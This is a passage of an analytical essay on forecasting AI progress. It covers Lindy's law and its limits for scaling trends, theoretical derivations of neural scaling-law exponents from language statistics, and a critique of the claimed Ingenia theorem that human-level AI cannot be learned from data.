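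Gott's rule gives any dog an even chance of living to twice its present age. In 1999 Caves tested this by finding six dogs over ten years old and offering to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live that long. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole sample. Caves would have won all six bets. He concludes that Gott's rule is the best available when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scales, but that most human activities have them.

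AI's growth has several possible limits, including how long it takes to build data centres and how much investors can afford. Suppose it depends on spending that cannot continue for more than ten years and is equally likely to stop in any of them. The chance that the spending stops in the first two years is 20%, almost the same as Alexander's 22%. If it lasts eight years, it is certain to stop in the next two, whereas under Lindy's law the chance would be only 12%. Ord shows that the Lindy effect can hold even when the risk of ending rises over time, provided that nobody knows the scale of the risk and it grows no faster than a power of time. If the risk grows exponentially, as it does for ageing humans, the effect disappears. The effect might therefore not hold for a trend that uses exponentially growing amounts of money and electricity.

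Alexander would accept much of this, since he offers Lindy's law only for conditions of "true ignorance" and recommends using a model wherever possible. The 22% is therefore a starting point, which information about AI can raise or lower. Data centres already under construction make a stop within two years less likely. But if the cost of the largest training run tripled every year, it would grow about 2,200-fold in seven more years, so even odds of lasting until 2033 seem too high unless cheaper methods take over.

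### Reference classes and surviving trends

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the present one. AI could belong with computing trends, many of which have lasted for decades, or with investment booms, which usually haven't. It could also belong with earlier approaches to AI that stalled. Each class gives a different typical lifespan, and a forecaster who already has a conclusion in mind can usually find a class that supports it. Although Lindy's law uses only the trend's own age, someone still has to decide what the trend is. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises this difficulty for the law in general. For AI, each of the three rows of the table defines the trend differently.

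Another objection is that people notice the trends that have survived. Imagine 1,000 investment funds, each with a 50% chance of beating the market in any year. By luck alone, about eight of them will beat it seven years running. Lindy's law gives each of the eight a 7/8 chance of beating it the next year, but the true chance is still 50%. Someone could work this out from how quickly the other funds dropped out, but not from the eight survivors alone. People may also pay most attention to a trend while it is growing fastest, which on a sigmoid is the halfway point.

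Proponents can fairly reply that METR's trend has continued since METR published it in March 2025. People may have noticed the trend because of its past, but that can't explain what happened afterwards. This reply doesn't help with the choice of reference class. For that problem, the best protection is to name several plausible classes before calculating and to report the whole range of results.

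### Known limits

Lindy's law can do badly when a trend is close to a limit, as airspeed records show. Alexander describes three or four generations of aircraft engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better kind replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster. That record dates from 1976, 73 years after the first powered flight. Lindy's law would then have put the chance of the trend ending within a year at only 1 in 74, yet the record still stands. Alexander answers that an engineer who knew the engines and an economist who knew the demand could have predicted this without the law.

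Transistors have an even clearer limit, because they can't shrink below the size of a few atoms. But a limit on one source of progress doesn't necessarily limit the result people care about. After processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, chipmakers still increased how much calculation each chip could do by putting more processors on it. A sceptic who names a limit, such as the supply of human-written text, also has to argue that developers won't find a way around it. Proponents can't assume a replacement will always arrive in time, because none did for airspeed.

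### Who has to argue

Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who claim that AI will never reach a particular level. This is fair because "never" is a strong claim, but the same default applies to proponents too. Under Lindy's law, the current trend has a 78% chance of lasting another two years, a 50% chance of lasting seven and a 33% chance of lasting 14. These are also the chances that AI will reach levels that far away on schedule, though it might still reach them more slowly after the trend ended. A proponent who is sure that AI will reach a level 14 years away on schedule therefore needs a model as much as a sceptic who is sure that it won't.

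Someone who says only that the evidence doesn't show AI will reach a given level has less to prove, and need only point out a gap in the proponent's argument. But the sceptic isn't entitled to conclude from such a gap that AI will fall short, though people often do.

They also tend to check their opponents' arguments more strictly than their own. In 2014 Alexander coined the phrase "isolated demand for rigour" for holding an opponent to a standard that one does not apply to oneself. For example, on the sceptical side, Ge and colleagues call for more rigour in evaluating forecasts but gave their paper a firmer title after their own sigmoid had failed. A sceptic who dismisses METR's rising trend because the tasks are too tidy should give no weight to a plateau on the same tasks.

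On the other side, Alexander asks sceptics who claim to model AI progress whether they have calculated the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic improvement, and whether they can say where existing models go wrong. These are good questions, but they become an isolated demand for rigour when they come from a proponent whose own forecast is a straight line through past scores. Alexander mostly avoids making such a demand by letting sceptics use Lindy's law instead, and admits to not knowing what the law's assumed distribution of lifespans means for AI. But a sceptic who dates the start of the trend to September 2024, and concludes that it had a 55% chance of ending within two years, has met the challenge on Alexander's own terms.

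### Deciding without a winner

Courts have a rule for who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Governments and companies planning for AI have no such rule, and they have to make decisions before anyone has proved that scaling will or will not advance AI. Deciding to do nothing also carries risks.

Decision-makers need to know whether a change in the probability would change the best choice. If a trend lasting two more years would cause a loss of 100, and a precaution costing 10 would prevent that loss, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 10%. It is therefore worth taking whether the trend started in 2019, which gives it a 78% chance of lasting, or in September 2024, which gives it 45%. If the precaution costs 60, it is worth taking at 78% but not at 45%, so the start date matters and better evidence could be worth paying for.

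This reasoning doesn't justify every precaution against a large enough loss, because a precaution may not work, and the money could do good elsewhere. If the precaution that costs 10 had only a one-in-five chance of preventing the loss, its expected benefit would be about 16 with the earlier start date and 9 with the later one, so even the cheap precaution would be worth buying only with the earlier date.

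## Deriving scaling laws from theory

Alexander recommends Lindy's law only to people who have no model of the process behind a trend. Researchers have such models for one part of the scaling argument, the fall in loss as training data grow. Fitting a scaling law to past results gives only a slope, but researchers can also derive the slope from other facts, such as how words are distributed in text. A derivation explains why the law holds, and anyone who knows its premises can look for signs that one of them is about to fail.

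In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the exponent of a scaling law from two measurements of text, with no adjustable constants. Their theory covers data-limited training, in which the model is large enough and trains for long enough that only the amount of text limits its performance.

### From word statistics to an exponent

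A nearby word is usually a strong clue to the next one, and a word fifty places back is a weak one. A model needs a lot of text to tell a weak clue from a coincidence, so more training text lets it use words from further back. The derivation turns this idea into a formula:

1. Count how often each token appears n places after each other token, and subtract the frequency expected if the two were unrelated. The strongest pattern in the resulting table fades with distance as n^(−β).
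2. In a sample of P training tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of a size proportional to P^(−1/2).
3. A model can start to use tokens n places back once their correlation is stronger than this noise.
4. The usable context, n*, is therefore the distance at which n^(−β) equals P^(−1/2), up to a constant. It grows as P^(1/(2β)).
5. Even an ideal predictor that sees the previous n tokens is uncertain about the next one. This uncertainty, the conditional entropy, falls towards a floor as n^(−γ).
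6. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its usable context, its excess loss (the loss above the floor) is roughly the excess uncertainty at n*. That falls as (n*)^(−γ), which is P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained models on different amounts of each and measured how quickly the loss fell.

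| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (uncertainty) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (correlation) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed, first 5 points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, longest fit reported | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

The observed ranges are 95% intervals. On TinyStories, the predicted exponents imply that ten times as much text makes the usable context about 3.7 times as long and cuts the excess loss by 35%. On WikiText, it cuts the excess loss by 28%.

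The match is good, although the TinyStories exponent drifts down as the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expected the law to break down once the usable context approached the longest context a model could process.

Many wrong theories could produce one number near 0.15, so another test by Cagnetta and colleagues is more convincing. They plotted a separate loss curve for each context length n, then rescaled the loss by n^γ and the amount of data by n^(2β). If the theory is right, the curves should fall on top of each other, and they roughly do. The exception is a Llama-style model on TinyStories, whose curves line up best with β at about 0.65. That value would predict an exponent of 0.25, yet the model's overall loss still fits 0.185, a discrepancy they leave unexplained.

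### How strong each step is

| Step | Kind of support | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations fade as n^(−β) | Measured regularity | On WikiText, the rate changes beyond about 32 tokens |
| Noise falls as P^(−1/2) | Deduction | It treats the sampled token pairs as independent |
| A model can use a token once its correlation exceeds the noise | Heuristic | On some artificial data, one kind of network does better than this |
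| Usable context grows as P^(1/(2β)) | Deduction | It depends on the three steps above |
| Uncertainty falls as n^(−γ) | Measured regularity | The WikiText estimate uses only the first three points of the curve |
| The model quickly learns to use its whole usable context | Heuristic, with some experimental support | It should fail for shallow networks |
| Excess loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)) | Deduction | It depends on all the steps above |

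The algebra is sound, but two heuristic steps make the whole argument a heuristic one, and the experiments are what make it persuasive.

The prediction depends mainly on the assumption that the model learns fast within the usable context. Suppose its remaining mistakes within that context shrink as P to the power of −δ, where P is the amount of data. The excess loss then falls as P to the power of −δ or −γ/(2β), whichever is slower. If δ were 0.1 on TinyStories, ten times the data would cut the excess loss by only 21%, and the exponent would no longer follow from the statistics of the text.

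Cagnetta and colleagues estimated δ for contexts of up to 12 tokens in one kind of model trained on TinyStories, and got a value above 0.185 every time. But they subtracted a fitted floor from the loss when estimating δ and not when estimating γ. Subtracting a floor makes the estimated exponent larger, so the comparison is somewhat biased towards their assumption.

Measuring γ also requires trained models, because nobody can count every possible context of even ten tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the text from the loss of their best-trained models, so the prediction is less independent of the result than it first appears. But they used how loss varies with context length in one model to predict how it varies with the amount of data across many models, and several architectures gave similar values of γ.

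Their evidence comes from small models, mostly with 98 million to 600 million parameters, and from usable contexts of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Developers now train models on trillions of tokens, with context windows of 100,000 tokens or more. At the TinyStories value of β, extending the usable context from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much text.

The power law for uncertainty may not hold exactly in larger models either. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) examined models with one to eight billion parameters on a large collection of web text. For the Qwen and Llama models, uncertainty at first fell faster than a power law as the context grew.

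A derivation can predict when a scaling trend will change. WikiText's correlations fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory predicts that the scaling exponent will change once the usable context passes that length. Someone extending a fitted line would have no reason to expect this change until the loss departed from the line.

### Theorems that start from Zipf's law

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, takes a more rigorous route and proves a chain of theorems linking four regularities:

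- **Zipf's law:** the k-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k.
- **Heaps' law:** the number of different words grows as a power of the text's length, so longer texts keep introducing new words, but less and less often.
- **Hilberg's hypothesis:** the total information in a text of t tokens is a steady amount per token plus an extra amount that grows as t^b, with b below 1.
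- **Neural scaling:** the excess loss of a model trained on t tokens can't keep falling faster than t^(−(1−b)).

Dębowski gets from counting words to measuring information by assuming that text resembles a "Santa Fe process". In its simplest form, each token names a numbered fact and states whether it is true. The first mention of fact 17 gives new information, but every later mention must agree with it, so the stated truth value is then predictable. If the mentions follow Zipf's law, the training text always leaves out some rare facts, and a model can only guess whether those are true.

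The theorems are proved, so any doubt concerns the bridge premise that real text is similar enough to the Santa Fe process. Dębowski calls the process a mathematical abstraction, not a literal account of how people produce language. The process requires every fact to contain some information that can't be worked out from earlier facts. In real text, a reader can often infer one fact from others, and a model that learned to do this well might improve faster than the process allows.

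The last theorem applies to any source of text that satisfies a version of Hilberg's hypothesis, not only to the Santa Fe process. Researchers using a compression program have estimated b at about 0.8 for collections of billions of words, which caps the data exponent at about 0.2. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla experiments (2022) gave an exponent of 0.28, and a later refit of the same data gave 0.37. If the theorem's conditions hold for that text, either its true b is smaller than 0.8 or the loss curve must eventually become shallower.

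This result puts an upper limit on how fast loss can fall, but it doesn't guarantee that a real model will keep improving at that rate or at all. It is also weakest on compute, which forecasters extrapolate most often. Dębowski represents compute by a measure of information, admits that the justification is fragile, and knows of no complete derivation of the scaling law for compute.

Zipf's law can also limit what a small model can represent. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives how loss depends on a model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). The model is a toy that predicts each token only from the one before, but the derived loss curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text.

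### Power laws without power laws in the data

Dębowski's theorems show that Zipf's law is enough to produce a scaling law under certain conditions, but not that it is necessary. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found that it isn't. They built a random network of 8,192 points, each linked to about 13 others on average. A random walk starts at one point and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen linked point. Neither the links nor the walks have any power-law structure.

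Barkeshli and colleagues trained small language models to predict the next point in such walks. Loss still fell as a power law of the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75. The power law's squared error was about 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve, but an exponential is only one alternative. They report that their fitted constants were sensitive to the range of data used.

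A power law is less surprising here than it may seem, because ordinary sampling error can produce one. Someone could learn the walk without a neural network by counting how often each point follows every other point. Barkeshli and colleagues prove that the excess loss of this counting method falls on average in proportion to 1/D, where D is the amount of data, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

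The statistics of the data still affected the exponents. When Barkeshli and colleagues moved from text generated from word-pair frequencies to real text, the exponent for model size fell from about 0.98 to about 0.50. The exponent for dataset size fell less, from about 0.55 to 0.41. So a straight line on a logarithmic plot isn't evidence that a model is learning the deep structure of language, but the slope may partly reflect what it is learning.

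### Do rival explanations weaken the extrapolation?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, disagree with Cagnetta and colleagues about where the exponent comes from. They argue that the text affects how high the curve starts, but that the exponent is close to 1/3 for any text because of softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. As a model becomes more confident, softmax produces smaller corrections, so learning slows down as a power law.

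They tested this on the eight Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they let the exponent vary for four of them, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the explanation to the softmax functions in a model's middle layers, but acknowledges that the origins of the power laws "remain debated".

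The exponents for data differ widely between studies. When the formula includes a minimum loss, the reduction in this table applies only to the loss above that minimum.

| Source | Floor | Exponent | Cut from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | No | 0.095 | 20% |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, WikiText (predicted) | No | 0.141 | 28% |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories (predicted) | No | 0.185 | 35% |
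| Chinchilla, original | Yes | 0.28 | 48% |
| Liu and Gore (theory) | Yes | 0.33 | 54% |
| Chinchilla, refitted | Yes | 0.37 | 57% |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, real text | Yes | 0.36 to 0.51 | 57% to 69% |

The exponents fitted with a floor are all above 0.2, while the rest are below 0.2. Liu and Gore suggest that Cagnetta's theory describes early training and their own describes later training. But some of the difference may come from whether the fit included a floor, since Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving it out nearly halved the exponent for model size in the Pythia models.

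An invented example shows why this matters for extrapolation. Suppose the true loss is 1.5 + 2/D^(1/3), with D in arbitrary units. The loss is 3.50 at D = 1 and 2.43 at D = 10. A power law without a floor, drawn through those two points, has an exponent of 0.16, compared with 1/3 in the true law. Despite its smaller exponent, it predicts too low a loss at D = 100, giving 1.68 when the true value is 1.93.

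If several rival mechanisms can each produce a power law, a short extrapolation doesn't depend on any one of them being the right explanation. For example, a carefully fitted curve is a reasonable guide to a training run with ten times as much data as the last one.

The differences between these explanations matter much more over long ranges, because each gives a different reason for the line to bend. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, a developer who runs out of new text can't extend the usable context, so progress from data stalls. Liu and Gore think training is limited mainly by the number of steps, so once a dataset is large and varied enough, developers could keep lowering the loss by training on the same text again. Cagnetta and colleagues trained their models on each dataset many times and found that its size still limited the loss, but their datasets may have been too small to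 test Liu and Gore's claim.

Both accounts predict a power law, so a fit to past losses can't distinguish them. A better test would be to train the same model on texts with different values of γ and β. Cagnetta's theory predicts different exponents, while Liu and Gore predict the same exponent with different coefficients. The exponents observed for TinyStories and WikiText over the first five points differ, which favours Cagnetta's theory for small models. Nobody has yet reported the same comparison at frontier scale.

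Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in held-out text across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to six billion parameters. A typical token's loss stayed level, dropped quickly and then levelled off again. The total loss fell smoothly because the models learned different tokens at different times, many early and progressively fewer later.

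This description is useful, but it doesn't explain why the learning times follow a power law, and it can't show how many learnable tokens remain beyond the data measured. Wang and colleagues showed that developers can change the curve. Loss fell 11% faster when they gave more weight to training examples that the model would soon be able to learn. A forecaster who treats the current curve as fixed may therefore be too pessimistic.

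### From loss to abilities

All these derivations predict only loss. The link between loss and abilities is still mostly empirical, and it has exceptions even when the training data stay the same. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differed in one training setting. After further training on reasoning tasks, a version whose loss before this training was 2.71 did noticeably better than one whose loss was 2.61.

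Theorists have tried to predict models' skills by making stronger assumptions. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) calculates how quickly models should become competent at combinations of skills. But it takes the scaling law as given and assumes that each piece of text draws on a random combination of underlying skills. If either premise is false, its results may not hold.

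Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, come closer to a derivation. They consider a model that writes N answers to a question, from which a checker picks the best. Success depends on coverage, which means that the model must not make good answers much rarer than they are in the training data. They prove that

coverage failure ≤ K / ln(N/e)

where coverage failure is the probability that an answer drawn from the training distribution is at least N times rarer under the model, and K is the model's excess loss added up over a whole answer. With an excess loss of 0.1 per token and an answer of 1,000 tokens, K is 100. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one half would then take about 10⁸⁷ attempts. The bound is true but useless for forecasting.

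Chen and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can improve coverage much faster than this bound suggests. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage didn't get worse as answers got longer, even though K grew. But coverage sometimes got worse during training while the loss kept improving, so the loss alone couldn't predict success.

Their main results assume that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the training distribution exactly. Applying them to a task also requires assuming that the training data contain successful answers at a reasonable rate. If one answer in ten is correct, a model with good coverage can find a correct one by trying repeatedly. Nobody can measure that rate for an unsolved problem, so the theorems can't predict whether a larger model will solve it.

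## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

The theorems on coverage assume that some setting of a model's parameters would reproduce the training distribution. A sceptic can accept that such a setting exists but doubt that anyone could find it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that no learning method could find a suitable program for human-like or human-level AI in a realistic time.

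The six authors work in cognitive science, computer science and philosophy. They named their result the Ingenia theorem after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The theorem concerns the difficulty of finding a program, not the limits on what a finished model can compute. If the authors interpret it correctly, every forecast of human-level AI from machine learning is wrong, however fast chips and algorithms improve.

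### Intractability, NP-hardness and reductions

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how quickly the work of solving it grows with the size of the input, n. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³, and intractable if no such method exists. At n = 100, a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would finish a method that takes n³ steps almost instantly, but would need about 40,000 years for one that takes 2ⁿ steps.

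Satisfiability, or SAT, is a standard example of a hard problem. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list, where a condition might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Checking a proposed choice is quick, but finding one may mean searching an enormous number of combinations. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast method, but nobody has proved it. Inferring that a problem is intractable because it is NP-hard therefore assumes that this belief is correct.

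To show that a problem is hard, theorists usually use a reduction, which solves one problem with the help of a method for another. For example, a machine that can only add, subtract, halve and square numbers can also multiply them, because

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2

If squaring were easy, multiplication would be easy too, so if multiplication is hard, squaring must be too. The argument assumes a machine that can square any number. If it could square only some numbers, multiplying two numbers might require a square that it couldn't compute.

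### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues describe a situation as a string of n ones and zeros, and a behaviour as another string of ones and zeros. For each situation s, some set of behaviours B_s, out of all possible behaviours B, is what a human might do. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples of situations and behaviours as needed from a distribution D. The task is to find a program, no longer than a given limit K, for an algorithm A that satisfies

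Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something a human might do in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be one a human might choose, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat it. Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed with probability δ(n).

Both ε and δ can be very small, as long as they are non-negligible, meaning at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, picking one at random succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin over chance of 1/n², the algorithm needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time.

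The standard for success is deliberately low. The data also contain no errors or sampling bias, and Dr. Ingenia is guaranteed that a suitable algorithm exists. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real developers face a harder problem, so if Dr. Ingenia's is intractable, theirs must be too.

### The reduction

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge is somewhat unnatural. It supplies examples of n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length, however slow, is right more often than

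1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c))

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With n = 100 and c = 0.5, this limit is about 50.1%. The question is which of the two is true. Perfection and guesswork sound easy to tell apart, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable, given the usual assumption about NP.

Now suppose someone had a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. The proof uses it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

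1. Give M the labelled strings as if they were situations and human behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Test the program that M returns on fresh examples and count how many labels it gets right.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program, since M only has to succeed some of the time.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly find one that beats chance within enough attempts. If no program beats chance, M can't find one. With n = 100 and a margin of 1%, a successful program would get about 51,000 of 100,000 test labels right, compared with at most about 50,100 in the chance case, and that difference is much too large to be luck. Every step takes polynomial time, so a fast M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules that out, so a fast M can't exist.

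### The conclusions van Rooij and colleagues draw

They conclude that AI resembling a human mind is "astronomically unlikely" to appear within the next few decades, and that the systems companies build in the meantime are "decoys". These may seem human in casual use, they argue, but careful tests will expose errors in exponentially many situations. They think the same holds for any substantial part of the mind, such as language or reasoning. Developers also could not build the parts separately and then join them, because doing both quickly would amount to a fast method for building the whole.

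Even if the theorem applies to human behaviour, it doesn't by itself support the claim about "the next few decades". Intractability describes how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger, not how much work a problem of a particular size takes. A method that takes 1.001ⁿ steps is exponential, yet at n = 10,000 it needs only about 22,000 steps, compared with a trillion for a method that takes n³. Supporting the claim would require estimates of the size of the human problem and the constants in the formula, and van Rooij and colleagues give neither.

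They also expect learning to require an astronomical number of examples, but the theorem is about running time. In the perfect case, if the program has at most 1,000 bits, any program within that limit that agrees with 7,000 random examples is almost certain to be right at least 90% of the time. A modest amount of data can therefore be enough to identify a good program, but searching through roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates to find one is hard.

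Van Rooij and colleagues claim that existing systems miss even the theorem's low bar, which looks wrong for written language. Suppose a person might continue a text with any of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so a random choice would succeed 2% of the time. Language models write fluent text, which they couldn't do if their tokens fitted only slightly more often than that. A system can differ from people in many measurable ways and still beat chance by a wide margin, so the claim doesn't follow from the several studies they cite in which rigorous testing showed AI systems behaving unlike people.

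### Two distributions with the same name

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the main flaw is in step 1 of the reduction. M was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the reduction gives it strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on these, just as a machine that squares only some numbers may be no help with a given multiplication.

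Van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for two different distributions. When they introduce the problem, D generates human responses to situations. In the full proof in the appendix, they require the learning method M to work "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work under this second definition, where D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. But the problem then becomes learning any pattern that can be generated efficiently, and theorists have known since the 1980s that no efficient method can do this, under the usual assumptions.

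To show that the argument must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics doesn't change, so the argument would equally show that no program can learn to classify ImageNet, which programs have been doing since 2012. Guerzhoy's other example avoids the possible objection that ImageNet is a single finite collection, while the theorem is about growing inputs. A program can easily learn to tell whether the average brightness of an image is above or below a threshold, for images of any size, but the argument would make that intractable too.

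This also undermines the claim that the real problem must be at least as hard as the idealised problem. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier by providing perfect data and setting a low standard for success. But they also made it harder by requiring a method that works for every distribution, whereas real developers need one that works for the distribution they have.

### Hard in the worst case, easy in a particular one

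NP-hardness is a statement about the worst case. It means that no fast method handles every input, assuming the usual belief about NP, but many individual inputs may still be easy. Guerzhoy gives the example of 2-SAT, the version of SAT in which every condition has only two parts. Take these three conditions:

- x is true, or y is true.
- x is false, or y is true.
- y is false, or z is true.

Whatever x is, one of the first two conditions forces y to be true, and the third then forces z to be true. When a condition has two parts and one fails, the other must hold, so a computer can follow the consequences without guessing. When a condition has three parts and one fails, there is still a choice between the other two, and these choices can multiply. SAT is NP-hard, but every 2-SAT problem is easy, so showing that a particular SAT problem is hard takes more than showing that it is a SAT problem.

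The same contrast appears in learning. In two hypothetical worlds, a situation is a string of 100 bits and the correct behaviour is a single bit. In the first world, the behaviour always copies one particular bit of the situation, and the learner has to find out which. In the second, the behaviour is the output of a secure encryption function with a secret key. A short, fast program generates the behaviour in each world, so both distributions satisfy the theorem's conditions.

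A learner that tries all 100 copying rules will almost certainly find the right one in the first world after 20 examples, since each example eliminates about half of the wrong rules. In the second world it will do no better than tossing a coin, and neither will any other fast learner if the encryption is secure. No fast method works in both worlds, but only because none works in the second. The theorem doesn't show which world human behaviour resembles more.

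Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Guerzhoy notes that a model of human chess moves has to respect the rules of chess, and that natural images have their own structure, so many possible distributions can be ruled out before training begins. But structure doesn't guarantee that learning is easy, since encryption is also highly structured and is still hard to learn from data.

### What a repaired proof would need

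Guerzhoy doesn't rule out a better proof but sees several barriers to one. One is that a theorem about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. One way around this would be to show that human behaviour is varied enough to count as "almost" arbitrary. Van Rooij has stressed that the distribution in the proof isn't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample it efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows distributions full of strings that no person would produce.

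Another approach would be to find hard problems inside human behaviour. People can follow algorithms, including ones whose output is very hard to predict, so the data might contain unlearnable parts. However, people can keep only a few things in mind at once and usually do long calculations on paper. Learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps, and the task may become pointless if they don't. A system doesn't need to predict a message encrypted with a secret one-time pad (a random key used only once) to reach human level, because people can't predict one either. And since the theorem measures performance as an average over situations, a small unlearnable part wouldn't stop a system from reaching the required level.

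A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs one. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no learner does better than another when performance is averaged over all possible problems, so a learner that does well on some problems must do worse on others. The learner that tried copying rules had a bias that suited one world and was useless in the other. Convolutional networks, which made the early progress on ImageNet, detect the same local patterns anywhere in an image, which suits photographs. Guerzhoy acknowledges that we may never find a good inductive bias for human-level AI, but nobody has proved that none can be found.

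Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human behaviour comes from some algorithm, and they allow that it may be fast. If it is, a "learning method" that ignores its data and prints that algorithm would immediately solve the problem for human behaviour. Nobody knows how to write this method, but it exists, so a proof that no efficient method exists can't succeed for one fixed distribution. The proof has to show that no single efficient method works for every distribution in some family. The argument could reasonably be rebuilt on the premise that Dr. Ingenia doesn't know in advance what human behaviour is like and must therefore prepare for many possibilities. But developers already know a great deal about human behaviour, so the proof would have to show that no single efficient method works for all the possibilities they can't exclude.

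None of this proves that human-level AI can be learned. Guerzhoy writes that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown learning from human behaviour to be intractable, but that nobody has shown it to be tractable either. Guerzhoy also agrees with them that there is no proof that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable.

### Children and evolution

Children learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, from a limited number of examples. This is strong evidence against the further claim that human behaviour is too hard for any efficient learner. The theorem applies to children too, because it covers every fast method and van Rooij and colleagues accept that the mind is a computation. But children's success doesn't contradict the theorem, since they don't learn arbitrary distributions and would also fail in the encryption world.

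A defender of the proof might reply, correctly, that children start with inherited brain structure and learn by acting as well as watching. But inherited structure is an inductive bias, and the formal problem allows a method to have any bias. A defender who makes this reply therefore concedes that human behaviour is learnable with the right bias, which leaves open whether engineers can find it.

Evolution produced that structure, and Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, asks how it could have done so if the task is intractable. Anyone who thinks that physical processes made humans, and that no physical process can efficiently produce human-level language, has to accept either that the usual assumption about NP is false or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds the first easier to believe. This dilemma is slightly too simple,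 because intractability doesn't tell us how unlikely success is at one particular problem size. But that objection applies equally to van Rooij and colleagues' predictions about the next few decades.

Evolution's task was also easier than Dr. Ingenia's because it didn't require matching an existing pattern of behaviour. Whatever humans turned out to do became human behaviour, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to evolution. Nor does it apply directly to much of what scaling forecasts cover. A system that proves theorems or writes software well enough to replace an expert may work quite differently from the expert, and developers can train it by rewarding correct results. Van Rooij and colleagues refer to "human-like or human-level" AI, but their formal definition covers only human-like AI.

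The main text of their paper doesn't discuss children or evolution as possible counterexamples. It comes closest when it distinguishes running a mind from finding one. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that everything a human mind computes may be tractable, and argue that the difficulty is in finding the program. That explains how people can think quickly, but not how children acquire human behaviour or how evolution arrived at a brain that can.

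### How the claim has been restated

Guerzhoy's critique has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Their public statements have been at least as strong as the paper's claims. In a press release carried by ScienceBlog, Guest said there would "never be enough computing power" to create AGI through machine learning, because natural resources would run out first.

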